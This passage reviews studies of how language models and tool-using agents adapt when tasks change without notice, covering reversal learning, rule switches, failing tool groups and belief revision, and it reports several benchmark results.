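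Writing the expected gain into the prompt helped only partly. Eleven models expanded more often when the gain was larger, but ignored the price and the number of rounds left. Three models that could reason at length before answering, including Qwen 3 8B, weighed the gain, the price and the rounds left roughly as the reference does. When these three had to estimate the gain from the history, only Qwen finished its reasoning, and it failed to estimate the gain.

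### Reversals and silent changes in larger models

Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe (2025) wrote in *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* that even the most advanced AI systems could not match the flexibility of small animals in changing environments. Results from tests on larger models are more mixed.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) used a reversal learning task. A person or model sees one of four nonsense words, answers "left" or "right", and learns the payoff. The task switches without notice between two environments, and every correct answer in one is reversed in the other. The first error after a switch is unavoidable. A learner with a separate estimate for each word would then have to relearn all four, while one that stores both environments can reverse its answers to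 the other three at once.

One study tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, all from 2025, along with open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A session counted as showing inference if accuracy on the trial right after the first error was above chance. People had such sessions far more often than the models did, and the four commercial models generally had them more often than the open ones. Among the open models, the share of such sessions rose with model size. In these sessions, people recovered to over 90% correct after one error and models to about 80%. This steep recovery is partly a result of how sessions were selected, because the same trial determines which sessions count. The commercial models also had only 27 sessions in total.

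The open models showed inference in 16.2% of sessions. After further training on other sequences of the same task, with different words and orders, they showed it in 76.1%, and their accuracy on the trial after the first error rose from 0.45 to 0.77.

Results on older tests of this kind also vary. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), models sorted cards by a rule that changed without warning. All except DeepSeek found the first rule in fewer rounds than people, but this measures only learning before any change. Fitted parameters suggest that the models also reacted more strongly than people to negative feedback, which is more relevant to how they adapt to a change. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a model trained on people's choices, on a task with two options whose payoffs swapped at trial 50. On average,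 Centaur shifted only weakly to the better option, and in some runs it never shifted, although its training data included a similar task with several reversals.

For agents, which are models that act through software tools, the change may be a tool that stops working. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave four models three groups of scheduling tools that did the same job. Only one group worked at a time, and the working group could change without notice after turns 15, 40 and 65 of 90. The first two columns of the table give the share of turns completed after turn 40. The last two give a score that is high only if nearly all calls go to the working group after every change.

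| Model | Completed, no change at turn 40 | Completed, change to a group that had never worked | Score, ordinary prompt | Score, prompt to switch after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 completed most turns after a change because it called several groups at once. It did this even when nothing had changed, and only about half its calls went to the working group. After a change to a group that had never worked, that share was a quarter. This resembles predicting the average, and it was a sensible policy here because useless calls did not count against completion. These extra calls were the main reason for its low score. When instructed to reuse whatever worked last and to switch after a failure, it followed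 the changes closely. The same instruction barely helped the two weakest models.

Some changes are harder to notice than others. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents learn which factors affect an outcome, and then the rules change without warning. In 17.7% of episodes, the agents noticed that some factors had replaced others but missed that another factor's effect had reversed. In 4.1%, they noticed the reversal but missed the replacement. An agent that misses a reversal keeps using a factor that still matters, but in the wrong direction.

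*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tests old beliefs that come from training or habit rather than from earlier in the prompt. It pairs ordinary command-line tasks with variants that break an assumption GPT-5.5 had relied on. With little reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini solved 85.4% of the ordinary tasks and 41.5% of the variants, while GPT-OSS-120B solved 75.0% and 22.2%. More reasoning raised success on the variants by 20.4 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini and 13.1 for GPT-OSS-120B, but had no consistent effect on Kimi-2.6.

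An agent can also keep its beliefs outside the language model, as explicit rules that it can delete. In *EvoBelief* (2026), an agent has to open a locked door, and the key that works changes after 20 of 40 episodes. When the agent's rule about the key fails, it discards the rule, experiments again and returns to its earlier success rate. An agent with frozen rules rarely succeeds on the harder versions, but those versions also contain hidden conditions that it never learned, so only part of its failure comes from the switch.
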